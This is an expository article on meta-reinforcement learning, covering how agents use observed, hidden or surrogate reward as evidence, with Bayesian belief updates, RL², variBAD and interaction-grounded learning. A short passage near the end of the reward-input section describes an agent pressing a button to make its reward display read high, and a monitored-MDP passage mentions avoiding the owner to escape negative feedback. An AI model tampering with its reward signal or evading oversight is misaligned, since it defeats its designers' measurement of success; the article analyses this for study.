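# Meta-reinforcement learning with visible, hidden and partly observed reward

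## Reward as a training signal and reward as something the agent sees

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment that returns a number, the reward, and a training algorithm changes the agent so that it collects more reward in future. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains one agent on many related tasks so that it learns how to adapt to a new one. In the best-known versions, the agent receives its own past rewards as an input while it adapts, but this is optional. A training algorithm can use a reward to change an agent's weights, the adjustable numbers in its neural network, without the agent observing that reward. The agent must then judge how well it is doing from other evidence, if there is any.

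*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023), now titled *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, explains the field with the example of a robot chef. A company sells the robot to households, and each kitchen keeps its pots, spices and utensils in different places. Learning each kitchen from scratch would take too long, and an untrained robot's random behaviour could be dangerous. So the company first trains the robot in many kitchens, where it learns how to adapt quickly to a new one. The definitions below all use this example, with a few more chores added.

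### Tasks, policies and what the agent cannot see

The usual formal description of a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, the probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving from one state to the next, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For the robot, the state is the position of everything in the kitchen, including the robot, and an action is a movement. The reward might be +1 for a finished meal and −1 for water on the floor. One dinner, from start to finish, is an episode. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) uses "task" and "MDP" as synonyms, which is common in the field.

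A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of an episode is its discounted sum of rewards, $G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a meal adds about 0.35 to the return if the robot finishes it at step 10 but about 0.12 at step 20, so discounting favors finishing sooner. The best policy has the highest expected return.

Reward is not an input to the policy $\pi(a \mid s)$. Beck and colleagues define a reinforcement learning algorithm as a function from collected data (states, actions and rewards) to a policy. The algorithm needs rewards to produce the policy, which can then run without them. For example, a robot that has learned to cook well in one fixed kitchen can keep cooking after someone unplugs the device that measures its reward.

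Real kitchens have closed drawers, so the robot rarely sees the full state. A partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP) adds a set of observations and the probability of each one given the hidden state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought this theory from operations research into artificial intelligence. A single observation is a poor basis for choosing an action, so the policy has to depend on the whole history of observations and actions, or on a summary that keeps everything relevant.

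One such summary is the belief, which is the agent's probability distribution over whatever it cannot see, given everything it has observed. Suppose the cutlery is equally likely to be in the left drawer or the right one. If the robot opens the left drawer and finds towels, its belief moves entirely to the right drawer. The robot needs no reward to make this inference. Izadi and Precup (2005) pointed out in *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that the classical theory leaves reward out of belief updates. They argued that reward can help to tell hidden states apart, included it in the update, and found gains in speed and solution quality on several standard test problems. So in the older literature, reward scores the agent, and its use as evidence had to be justified. Meta-RL mostly starts from the opposite convention, in which the agent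 uses reward as evidence.

### An outer loop that changes weights, an inner loop that changes memory

Meta-RL assumes a distribution $p(M)$ over tasks, which here are kitchens. The slow outer loop draws a kitchen, lets the robot act there for a series of episodes, adjusts the weights $\theta$ to increase the reward earned over such a series, and repeats this for many kitchens. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, call the series of episodes on one task a trial. Their network keeps its memory between episodes within a trial and loses it when the trial ends.

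The inner loop is the fast adaptation inside a trial. The weights stay fixed and only the memory changes. A robot that found the spices during Monday's dinner walks straight to them on Tuesday, although no training took place in between. Some well-known methods also change the weights in the inner loop, by taking a gradient step on each new task, but the agents discussed here adapt through memory alone. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same division for networks that read their past from a context window. Pretraining is the outer loop, and the inner loop runs in the network's forward pass.

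If a trial has $H$ episodes and the first $K$ of them are free practice, the outer loop maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\sum_{k=K+1}^{H} G(\tau_k)\right],$$

where $G(\tau_k)$ is the return of episode $k$. With $K = 0$ every episode counts, and the robot has to look for the spices while it cooks. With $K = 2$ it can spend two evenings opening every cupboard at no cost to its score.

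Beck and colleagues also describe meta-RL as a special kind of POMDP. The hidden state is the pair $(M, s_t)$, meaning which kitchen this is and what is happening in it, and the belief becomes a distribution over kitchens. At each step the agent observes $(s_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$, which are the current state, its last action and its last reward. Beck and colleagues include the reward because the task's reward function is unknown, and the inner loop needs information about it to find the best policy.

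How much the robot benefits from seeing the reward depends on how the kitchens differ. If only the layouts differ, the robot can learn which kitchen it is in by opening drawers, and a reward input adds little. But when two owners have identical kitchens and opposite tastes in food, opening drawers won't reveal what the owner likes. The robot then needs either the reward or a surrogate signal, an observation from which it can partly infer the reward, such as the owner's expression at the first bite.

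### Two jobs for one number

The simplest policy-gradient method, a standard way to train such a network, shows where reward enters. Write $h_t$ for everything the agent has received up to step $t$ of a trial, and take the case in which every episode counts. The outer loop moves the weights along

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\; G_{\ge t}\right],$$

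where $G_{\ge t}$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ to the end of the trial. The factor $G_{\ge t}$ is reward doing its training job: it sets how strongly the update favours each action. The history $h_t$ is where reward may do its informing job, if the designer puts past rewards there.

If we remove the rewards from $h_t$, the formula still works, and the weights still move toward actions that led to more reward. But the agent can learn fewer behaviours, because two kitchens that differ only in their reward functions now produce the same histories for the same actions, and an agent cannot respond differently to identical histories. Conversely, once the company sells the robot and stops training it, a reward that the robot still receives can inform it but no longer changes its weights.

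The reward defines success whether or not anyone reports it to the agent. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors in the home. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it receives no negative reward, but the spill is still bad. The robot should not conclude from the missing feedback that all behaviour is equally good, or that it can do well by avoiding the owner. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes the same point with a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent stops observing rewards, but its task has not changed. A missing reward therefore differs from a reward of zero, which is a measurement.

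### Who has the reward

Whether the process that changes the agent has access to the reward is a separate question from whether the agent observes the reward while acting. Four combinations of answers matter for what follows.

| Case | Reward available for training | Reward in the agent's observations | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both loops have it | Always | Always | The robot reads its score after every step, in the training kitchens and in the home |
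| Only the outer loop has it | Always | Never | Sensors in the training kitchens feed the weight updates; the robot never gets their readings |
| The learner sees it sometimes, or at a price | Only when the learner sees it | Sometimes | The owner scores the robot when at home, or when the robot interrupts to ask |
| Nobody ever sees it | Never | Never | The owner has tastes that no one records; the robot sees only the owner's reactions |

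Most work on fast adaptation gives the reward to both the inner and outer loops. Beck and colleagues sort the alternatives by what supervision is available during meta-training, when the outer loop runs, and during meta-testing, when the finished agent meets a new task. They call the setting where reward is missing at test time "meta-RL with unsupervised meta-testing". For example, a company training a kitchen robot might compute the reward from expensive laboratory sensors that detect scratched counters, water damage and broken furniture, but be unable to install those sensors in every customer's house. Many methods for this setting remove the reward from the inner loop during meta-training too, so that the robot doesn't learn to rely on an input it will lose. An agent that adapts through memory needs no further change, provided that something else it observes correlates with reward. If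 the inner loop takes gradient steps, the gradient contains the return, so several methods replace the return with a learned estimate of how good each action was.

A milder variant keeps a sparse reward, one that is mostly zero, at test time and trains the outer loop on a denser one. The taxonomy also contains the reverse problem, unsupervised meta-RL, in which rewards are missing during training and available only at test time. The designers make up reward functions for training, for instance by rewarding behaviours for being distinct from one another, and hope that the reward at test time will resemble one of them. In other settings, expert demonstrations replace or supplement the reward.

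The survey restricts the case without test-time reward to problems where the agent can identify the task without reward information and only the dynamics vary between tasks. This fits the example of cupboards and drawers, but hidden reward in general is broader because owners' tastes can also vary, as long as the agent can infer them from a surrogate signal.

Language-model agents are mostly like the robot whose sensors feed only the outer loop. A grader (the program, model or person that computes the training reward) scores the attempt, and training uses that score to change the weights. *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026), for example, uses an outcome reward of 0 or 1. The model usually sees only tool output. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) formally describes the history the model acts on as containing observations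 and actions but no rewards.

### Settings written without an outer loop

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that chooses at each step both an action and whether to see the resulting reward, at a query cost $c > 0$. One motivating example is a clinical trial, where the rewards are patient outcomes and measuring them requires expensive medical tests. Rewards the agent doesn't see still count toward its objective. In a monitored decision process, a separate process called the monitor determines whether the agent sees the reward or the symbol ⊥, for "unobservable". *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) treats the setting with a query cost as a special case of this framework.

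Both frameworks describe a single learner with no outer loop, and this matters a good deal. In a single learner the two jobs of reward collapse into one. Q-learning, a common algorithm of this type, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run value of each action and updates it by

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left(r_t + \gamma \max_a Q(s_{t+1},a)\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If $r_t$ is missing, there is no number to put into the formula. Hiding the reward from such an agent also hides it from the training.

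To ask what a meta-trained agent would learn under these conditions, one has to add what the frameworks leave out: a distribution of such problems, and an outer loop that keeps the true reward throughout. With a query cost, the outer loop would maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(r_t - c\,q_t\right)\right],$$

where $q_t$ is 1 if the agent asked at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. Every $r_t$ enters this sum, and the agent's history contains only the ones it paid for. In the monitored version the history holds either a number or ⊥, and the monitor's own rewards and charges take the place of $-c\,q_t$. The closest thing to $p(M)$ in Krueger and colleagues' work is the prior distribution over reward functions from which their Bayesian agents start. Their experiments concern learners that had to manage on the rewards they saw, so any prediction for a meta-trained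 agent is an extrapolation from them.

### When nobody has the reward

With no reward for training either, learning can still succeed, under strong assumptions. In the setting of Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, the learner sees a context, acts, and receives a feedback vector, for example an electrical recording of a user's brain. A reward of 0 or 1 exists and remains unobserved. The learner fits a policy $\pi$ together with a decoder $\psi$ that turns feedback into a guessed reward, and compares the result with that of a policy $\pi_{\text{bad}}$ which acts at random. If the feedback depends on the context and action only through the reward, then

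$$V(\pi,\psi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}},\psi) = \left(V(\pi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\right)\Delta\psi,$$

where $V(\pi,\psi)$ is the average guessed reward, $V(\pi)$ the average true reward, and $\Delta\psi$ the amount by which the decoder scores real successes above real failures. The left side needs only observed quantities, so the learner can maximise it.

A reversed reading of the feedback can also make the product positive. If the decoder reads frowns as pleasure, $\Delta\psi$ is negative, and if the policy reliably annoys the owner, the other factor is negative too. Xie and colleagues rule this out by assuming that random actions fail sufficiently often. But if there are only two actions and one is always right, a random policy succeeds half the time, so the assumption cannot hold and the reversed reading can score as well as the true one.

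This approach also fails without informative feedback. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) gives a problem whose rewards are never observable as an example of a "hopeless" one. A robot trained in the sensor-equipped kitchens also sees no reward in a customer's home, but it can still cook well there because the outer loop used the sensor readings to set its weights.

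## The theory of adaptation when past reward is an input

Two papers from November 2016 set out the standard form of meta-RL, in which both loops receive the reward. An ideal agent would use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, to update its beliefs from the rewards it sees. There is a good argument that training pushes a network towards that ideal.

### The two designs of 2016

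In RL², the design of Duan and colleagues, the agent is a recurrent network, which passes a vector of numbers, its memory, from each step to the next. At step $t$ it receives the current state $s_t$, its last action $a_{t-1}$, the reward $r_{t-1}$ for that action, and a termination flag $d_{t-1}$, which is 1 if an episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. It then updates its memory $m_t$ and samples an action:

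$$m_t = f_\theta(m_{t-1}, s_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, d_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid m_t).$$

The first step has no previous action or reward, so the network gets placeholder values. The memory lasts for the whole trial, and the flag lets the network tell the start of a new episode from an effect of its last action. Duan and colleagues also tried resetting part of the memory after every episode and found no improvement.

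The outer loop counts the reward of every episode in the trial, so a poor first dinner is acceptable if what the robot learns from it improves the later ones enough.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, reached nearly the same design by starting from supervised learning. Hochreiter and colleagues had shown in 2001 that a recurrent network can learn how to learn if it receives, with each new question, the correct answer to the previous one. Reinforcement learning has no correct answers, so Wang and colleagues supplied the previous action and its reward instead. Each action then depends on every state, action and reward since the task began. The algorithm that tunes the weights also receives these rewards and maximises their sum.

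Wang and colleagues call the whole time spent on one task an "episode", while RL² calls it a "trial" and divides it into several episodes. Both designs reset the memory exactly when the task changes. The remaining differences are small. Wang's network has no termination flag, but on problems without states it receives the step number, which is useful because the best action can depend on how much time is left.

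### From past rewards to a belief

If different tasks call for different strategies, Duan and colleagues point out, the agent has to act on its belief about which task it is in. We can derive that belief from the history. Suppose that all tasks share the same starting states. The probability of a history $h_t$ in task $M$ is then a product over steps:

$$p(h_t \mid M) = \prod_{k<t} \pi(a_k \mid h_k)\; P_M(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k)\; p_M(r_k \mid s_k, a_k, s_{k+1}).$$

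The agent chooses its actions from the history alone, without knowing $M$, so the factor $\pi(a_k \mid h_k)$ is the same for every task and cancels when we normalise. The agent's own choices are no evidence about the task, but their results are. For a single step, this gives

$$b_{t+1}(M) \;\propto\; b_t(M)\; P_M(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\; p_M(r_t \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

The new belief in a task is proportional to the product of the old belief and the probabilities of the observed transition and the observed reward in that task. The first belief, $b_0$, is the distribution $p(M)$ from which the outer loop draws tasks.

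For example, suppose half of all households love spicy food. The top drawer contains chilli in 60% of those households and in 20% of the others. A spicy dinner earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 in a spice-loving household and 0.3 in the others, and otherwise earns 0. The robot opens the drawer and finds chilli, which raises its belief that the household loves spice from 0.5 to 0.75. It then serves a spicy dinner and receives a reward of 1, which raises the belief to 0.89.

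If the reward is not an input, the last factor drops out of the update and the belief stays at 0.75 after the dinner. Replacing the missing reward with zero would wrongly lower the belief to 0.46.

In some problems, the probability of the observed rewards is the only factor that updates the belief. One example is a bandit problem, in which the agent chooses among slot machines, called arms, with unknown payouts and no changing state. In *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, Binz and Schulz (2022) write the belief for such a problem as the prior times the probabilities of the observed rewards. An agent that doesn't observe rewards therefore keeps its prior, however many times it pulls the arms. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that their bandit agents performed at chance when they withheld the reward input.

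### The Bayes-adaptive policy

A belief does not yet determine an action. The agent also has to weigh what an action earns now against what it might learn from it. To do this, we treat the pair $(s, b)$ of state and belief as the state of a new decision problem, called a Bayes-adaptive MDP. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, call the pair a hyper-state. The best achievable value from step $t$ onwards satisfies

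$$V_t(s,b) = \max_a \left\{ \mathbb{E}_{M \sim b}\left[R_M(s,a)\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V_{t+1}(s', b')\right] \right\},$$

with a value of zero once the trial is over. The first term is the reward that the agent expects from the action, averaged over the tasks it still considers possible. The second averages over the next states and rewards that could follow, each of which leads to a new belief $b'$ through the update above. The Bayes-adaptive policy takes the maximising action in every hyper-state. No other policy has a higher expected return on tasks drawn from $p(M)$.

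A bandit problem from Wang and colleagues shows how the two terms trade off. Ten of its eleven arms look alike, but one of them, the target, always pays 5 and the other nine always pay 1. The eleventh arm pays a tenth of the target's number, so a payout of 0.3 means that arm 3 is the target. The agent gets five pulls. On the first pull, the informative arm pays 0.55 on average and an ordinary arm pays 1.4, so an agent that considered only the first term would never pull the informative arm. But pulling it once and then pulling the target four times earns 20.55 on average without discounting, while trying the ordinary arms one by one until the target turns up earns only 11. If the agent has only one pull, it can't use the information, so an ordinary arm is better.

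When the reward is not an input, the first term stays in the equation because the agent can still average over the reward functions it considers possible. With a belief of 0.75, the robot expects 0.675 from another spicy dinner whether or not it will see the score. The only change is that $b'$ no longer depends on the reward.

The equation is rarely solvable, because there are infinitely many beliefs and even updating one exactly is often infeasible. Researchers have exact solutions for some bandits and other small problems. For larger problems, they train a network and hope it comes close to the exact solution.

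### Why training pushes a network towards the optimum

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why this hope is reasonable. The network receives only the history, not the identity of the task. Suppose the company runs 1,000 training trials with the households described above, and in each one the robot opens the drawer and serves a spicy dinner. About 240 of the 500 spice-loving households produce the history "chilli, then a reward of 1", as do about 30 of the 500 others. The network receives the same inputs in all 270 trials, so it has to respond in the same way to each. The response with the highest average reward is therefore the best one for a mixture of 240 spice-loving households and 30 others, which corresponds to a belief of 0.89 that the household loves spice.

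The training data therefore already contains the belief, as a frequency. Ortega and colleagues write that the samples are "implicitly filtered according to Bayes' rule". The network only has to learn, for each history, the response that did best on average, so nobody has to program the update and the network doesn't have to calculate probabilities explicitly.

The memory must then retain whatever distinguishes histories that need different responses. For a coin of unknown bias, with all biases equally likely, it only needs to retain the numbers of heads and tails. After $n_H$ heads in $t$ tosses, the probability that the next toss is heads is $(n_H+1)/(t+2)$, so "heads, tails" and "tails, heads" can lead to the same memory state. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to predict such tosses and plotted its memory states in two dimensions. The plot closely resembled the grid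 of head and tail counts.

The argument requires that the memory start each trial in the same state and have enough capacity, and that training find the minimum of its objective, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". Acting is also harder than predicting, because the histories in the training data depend on the policy. A network that never pulls the informative arm will produce no data on how useful that arm is. Training must therefore improve the policy using histories that the current policy generates.

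*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandit tasks, all with known optimal solutions. After training, the networks' predictions were almost identical to the optimal ones, and they earned almost as much reward on the bandits as the optimal solutions did. Separate training runs began differently but converged on the same behaviour. This is strong support for the theory, but the tasks lasted only 20 steps and were simple enough to solve exactly.

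### VariBAD, where the belief is explicit

In RL², any belief about the task is implicit in the memory and is trained only by the return. VariBAD (Zintgraf and colleagues) trains the belief separately. A recurrent encoder takes the states, actions and rewards so far and outputs a probability distribution over a short vector $z$, which represents the unknown task. The policy receives the current state and the parameters of this distribution, so it can use the agent's uncertainty about the task as well as its best guess.

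A second network, the decoder, trains the encoder. Given $z$, it has to predict every transition and reward of the trial, including those still to come. The training maximises the sum over all steps $i$ of

$$\log p(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, z) + \log p(r_i \mid s_i, a_i, s_{i+1}, z),$$

with a penalty that keeps each new belief close to the previous one unless the data justify a change. These two terms correspond to the two likelihood factors in the belief update. After training, the decoder is no longer needed. Without it and its objective, variBAD reduces to RL².

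Zintgraf and colleagues illustrate variBAD with an agent that looks for a hidden goal on a grid of 25 cells. The reward is 1 for each step on the goal and −0.1 for each step elsewhere. The decoder's predicted chance of reward falls to zero in each cell the agent has searched, and the uncertainty about $z$ almost vanishes when the agent finds the goal. The paper compares variBAD with posterior sampling, a common shortcut in which the agent picks one possible goal at random in proportion to its belief, walks straight there, and then picks another, often retracing its steps. From the second episode onwards, an exact Bayes-adaptive agent performs as well as an agent that already knows the goal. VariBAD reaches that level in the third episode, and posterior sampling only in about the sixth.

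Later work supports training the belief on predictions. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, compared RL² with a similar network whose memory was trained to predict observations and rewards. Both came close to the optimal return on most tasks, but the memory of RL² did not match the compact ideal belief, even where its behaviour was nearly optimal. On a version of the eleven-armed bandit, RL² learned to pull the informative arm first but did not consistently use the information it gained, while the predictive network learned the optimal policy. Wang and colleagues had trained an agent to solve their version, but they made the payout easier to read by giving each possible value its own input unit. RL² can therefore represent the optimal policy, but training does not always find it.

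The Bayesian account is still in use. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes both RL² and variBAD in terms of belief updates.

### What the theory predicts

A trained agent should explore only where doing so can increase its reward within the trial, not out of general curiosity. A robot chef that opens every cupboard on its first evening in a kitchen may be acting optimally if it will cook there for a month, but not if it will cook there only once. Binz and Schulz likewise note that bandit problems with a short horizon need less exploration. Some information is never worth collecting. Beck and colleagues give the example of the decorations on the kitchen wall, which may differ from house to house without affecting how to cook a meal.

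The strategy should also fit the training distribution, because that distribution is the agent's prior. Suppose that in every training task the winning probabilities of two arms add up to 1. A loss on one arm is then as informative as a win on the other, and a good agent will use this. The same inference is wrong when the arms are independent, and Wang and colleagues found that agents trained on linked arms did worse on independent ones. If a task has zero probability under the prior, its probability stays at zero after every update, because each update multiplies it by a likelihood. A real network will still act in such a task, but the theory gives no reason to expect sensible behaviour. Zintgraf and colleagues expect that the inference will be wrong and that the policy will not have learned how to respond to unfamiliar beliefs.

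Networks can differ in how well they perform after a small shift in the task. Kuo and colleagues trained agents on a task with a tiger behind one of two doors, where listening for the tiger gave the right answer 70% of the time. They then tested the agents with listening accuracy raised to 80%. The predictive network scored about −16 and RL² about −26, although listening had become more reliable. The optimal policy for the training distribution is the same for both networks, so the gap must come from how each network represents what it has learned.

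The learned procedure need not resemble the algorithm that trained it, because the outer loop reinforces any mapping from histories to actions that earns a high return. The outer loop may learn slowly, with a fixed learning rate and random exploration, and still produce an agent that searches systematically and changes its behavior after one observation. An agent should, for instance, weight recent rewards more heavily when payouts drift quickly. Wang and colleagues found that their trained network adjusted its effective learning rate in this way.

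### How much the reward input is worth

We can measure the value of the reward input by comparing the best policy that has it with the best policy that lacks it:

$$\Delta = V^*_{\text{with reward input}} - V^*_{\text{without reward input}}.$$

The value of the reward input, $\Delta$, is never negative, because an agent can always ignore an input. In the eleven-armed bandit, an agent without the reward input learns nothing from its pulls. It can do no better than pull ordinary arms, which earns 7 on average over five pulls. An agent with the input earns 20.55 on average, so the input is worth 13.55. If the target arm has a lamp above it, the agent earns 25 with or without the reward input, so $\Delta$ is zero.

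The lamp makes the reward input useless without changing the payouts, because the agent can already see everything it would have learned from them. Reward is useful as evidence only to the extent that it adds to the other observations. If every task has the same reward function, the reward factor in the belief update is the same for every task and cancels. For example, the robot's score for a clean floor won't help it find out which kitchen it is in if the state already shows how clean the floor is. Ortega and colleagues likewise note that a designer has to supply the reward separately only if it isn't already a function of the agent's actions and observations.

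Even new information can be useless to the agent, either because it only distinguishes between tasks that call for the same actions or because it arrives on the last step. More generally, as Beck and colleagues put it, the agent needs to identify only those differences between tasks that change the optimal policy.

This also means that an agent can use reward as evidence without valuing the number it reads. The robot reads its score for a dinner after the dinner is over, so no later action can change what it earned. In the equation for the Bayes-adaptive policy, the observed reward affects future choices only through the belief. In the eleven-armed bandit, a payout of 1.0 from the informative arm is ten times as large as a payout of 0.1, but both are equally useful for later choices because either one identifies an arm that pays 5.

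The input doesn't have to look like a reward. If the designers reverse the sign of every reward before feeding it to the network but still train on the true rewards, the input contains the same information, so the best achievable return is the same. An optimal agent would treat a reading of −1 as evidence that it had earned +1. Wang and colleagues were already using the reward as a label when they gave each payout of the bandit its own input unit.

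The distinction matters most when an action can corrupt the reading. Suppose the robot can press a button that makes its display show 1 for the rest of the trial, while the outer loop still trains on the true reward. The optimal policy gains nothing by pressing the button and may lose useful evidence. If the outer loop trains on the displayed reward instead, pressing the button counts as success. In ordinary training the displayed and true rewards are always equal, so researchers cannot tell from the return whether a network uses the reading as evidence or pursues a high reading, and they disagree about which kind of network training tends to produce.

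## The theory of adaptation when reward is hidden and must be inferred

An agent can adapt to a new task without seeing the reward if it observes something else that depends on the reward. The belief update needs only one change. How the agent comes to know the relationship between this observation and the reward is harder to explain, and depends on whether the true reward was available in the outer loop.

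### A score outside the observations

In classical POMDP theory, reward is used to score the agent, but the agent does not observe it. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, explain that rewards exist to rank behaviours and, unlike observations, are not an intrinsic part of the environment. An agent that could see its reward could use it to infer the hidden state, which the standard problem does not generally allow. Izadi and Precup therefore changed the problem as well as the solution method when they added reward to the belief update. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Machines*, reconcile the two conventions by noting in a footnote that a designer who wants the agent to see the reward can always include it in the observation.

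Baisero and Amato prove that when the reward is left out, a summary of the agent's past can predict every future observation and still be unable to predict the reward. In their example, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells and earns a reward for picking up a load at one end and for dropping it at the other. It can see whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or somewhere in between, but not whether it is carrying anything. The load never affects what the agent sees, so a summary that only had to predict future observations could omit it, and the agent would then not know which way to go.

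This matters for designs like variBAD, which train the memory on predictions. If the encoder does not receive the reward, the decoder should still have to predict it during training. Otherwise the memory may lose information the policy needs.

### Putting a surrogate signal into the belief update

Write $y_t$ for the surrogate signal after step $t$, such as the owner's expression at dinner. If this signal depends on the step only through the reward, the reward factor in the belief update becomes

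$$p_M(y_t \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \sum_r p(y_t \mid r)\; p_M(r \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

The robot that has found chilli in the drawer believes with probability 0.75 that the household loves spicy food. A spicy dinner earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 in such a household and 0.3 in the others. If owners smile after 90% of the dinners that earn 1 and 20% of those that earn 0, the probability of a smile after a spicy dinner is 0.76 in a spice-loving household and 0.41 in the others. A smile therefore raises the robot's belief to 0.85, whereas seeing the reward of 1 itself would have raised it to 0.89. If owners smiled equally often after good and bad dinners, the belief would stay at 0.75.

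When the outer loop uses the true reward, the robot learns the figures of 90% and 20% from the frequencies in the training trials, so nobody has to supply them. It learns the prior over households the same way. The meaning of a smile is then encoded in its weights.

*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) separately trains a network to infer reward from facial expressions. The researchers filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi whose earnings determined the viewers' pay, and trained the network to predict the taxi's known rewards from their faces. The network did not receive the state of the game, so the researchers could reuse it on a different task, in which a robot sorts cans. Faces were a poor guide to reward, partly because a smile can express frustration as well as satisfaction. When six of the researchers tried to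 rank three kinds of event by reward from the recordings, their average rank correlation with the truth was 0.21, where guessing gives 0 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Learning to read feedback with no reward at all

Without a reward in training, the learner must work out how to interpret feedback as reward. In the interaction-grounded learning of Xie and colleagues, it fits a policy $\pi$ together with a decoder $\psi$ that turns feedback into a guessed reward. Here $x$ is the context, $K$ is the number of actions, $r$ is the unseen reward of 0 or 1, and $y$ is the feedback.

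Simply maximising the guessed reward fails, because a decoder that counts all feedback as success gets a perfect score with any policy. This is why the method subtracts the guessed reward of the random policy $\pi_{\text{bad}}$. If the feedback depends on the context and action only through the reward, or $y \perp (x,a) \mid r$, the average guessed reward of any policy is

$$V(\pi,\psi) = V(\pi)\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(y) \mid r=1] + (1 - V(\pi))\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(y) \mid r=0].$$

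Neither expectation depends on the policy, so the decoder's mistakes affect all policies alike. Subtracting the same expression for $\pi_{\text{bad}}$ leaves $(V(\pi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}}))\,\Delta\psi$, where $\Delta\psi$ is the difference between the two expectations.

A failing policy paired with a reversed decoder can score at most $V(\pi_{\text{bad}})$, since no policy can fall further below random than that. The correct pair is certain to score higher than the reversed pair if $(V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}}))\,\Delta\psi^* > V(\pi_{\text{bad}})$, where the stars mark the best policy and the best decoder. If exactly one of ten dishes is right and feedback reveals success perfectly, the correct pair scores 0.9 and the reversed pair 0.1.

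Xie and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. The learner sees an image of a digit and names it. The feedback is an image of a 1 if the answer is right and of a 0 if it is wrong. From 60,000 random guesses, the learner reached an accuracy of 82%. A learner that saw the reward reached 86%, and one trained on the correct labels reached 91%.

Sorting the feedback into two clusters and calling the rarer one success would work here, but Xie and colleagues construct ten problems for which no clustering method can work. In problem $i$, the feedback after a right answer is an image of the digit $i$, and after a wrong answer it is an image of some other digit. A random policy is right a tenth of the time, so in all ten problems each digit makes up a tenth of the feedback. A learner can therefore identify the digit that means success only from how the feedback relates to the contexts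 and actions.

Some assumption about the feedback is unavoidable. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) gives a case where the feedback is just a copy of the context and action, $y = (x,a)$, which together determine the reward. The reward is then perfectly decodable from the feedback, meaning that a correct decoder exists. But the learner gets no new information from the feedback, so for any problem that an algorithm solves there is another with identical observations on which it fails. Similarly, a photograph of the dinner table shows everything that determines whether the owner is pleased, but it is useless to a robot that doesn't know the owner's tastes.

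### Feedback that also depends on the action or the person

The independence assumption is often false. For example, someone watching a screen while wearing a brain scanner will produce signals that depend on what is on the screen as well as on whether it is right. The 2022 paper therefore allows the feedback to depend on the action too, and assumes only that it is independent of the context given the action and reward ($y \perp x \mid (a,r)$).

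The original objective can fail badly under this weaker assumption. Suppose that the context is a number from 1 to 10, the right action is to name it, and the feedback is the named number, plus one if the answer was right (10 wraps around to 1). The best policy and the random policy both produce every feedback value equally often, so the best policy scores 0 with every decoder. A policy that always answers 1 gets the feedback "1" in nine cases out of ten. With a decoder that counts "1" as success, this policy scores 0.8, although its answers are usually wrong. The paper instead pairs this policy with a decoder that accepts "2" and reports a score of 0.9. That looks like an error, since the pair scores 0, but the conclusion that the objective can fail still holds.

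The remedy is for the learner to train two functions separately for each action, one that predicts success from the context and one that predicts it from the feedback. The training favours functions that agree on real pairs of context and feedback but not on shuffled pairs. Once the action is fixed, only the reward connects the context with the feedback, so the functions must track either the reward or its exact opposite. To tell which, the learner needs a baseline policy for each action that succeeds clearly more or clearly less than half the time when it takes that action, and the learner must know whether it is more or less.

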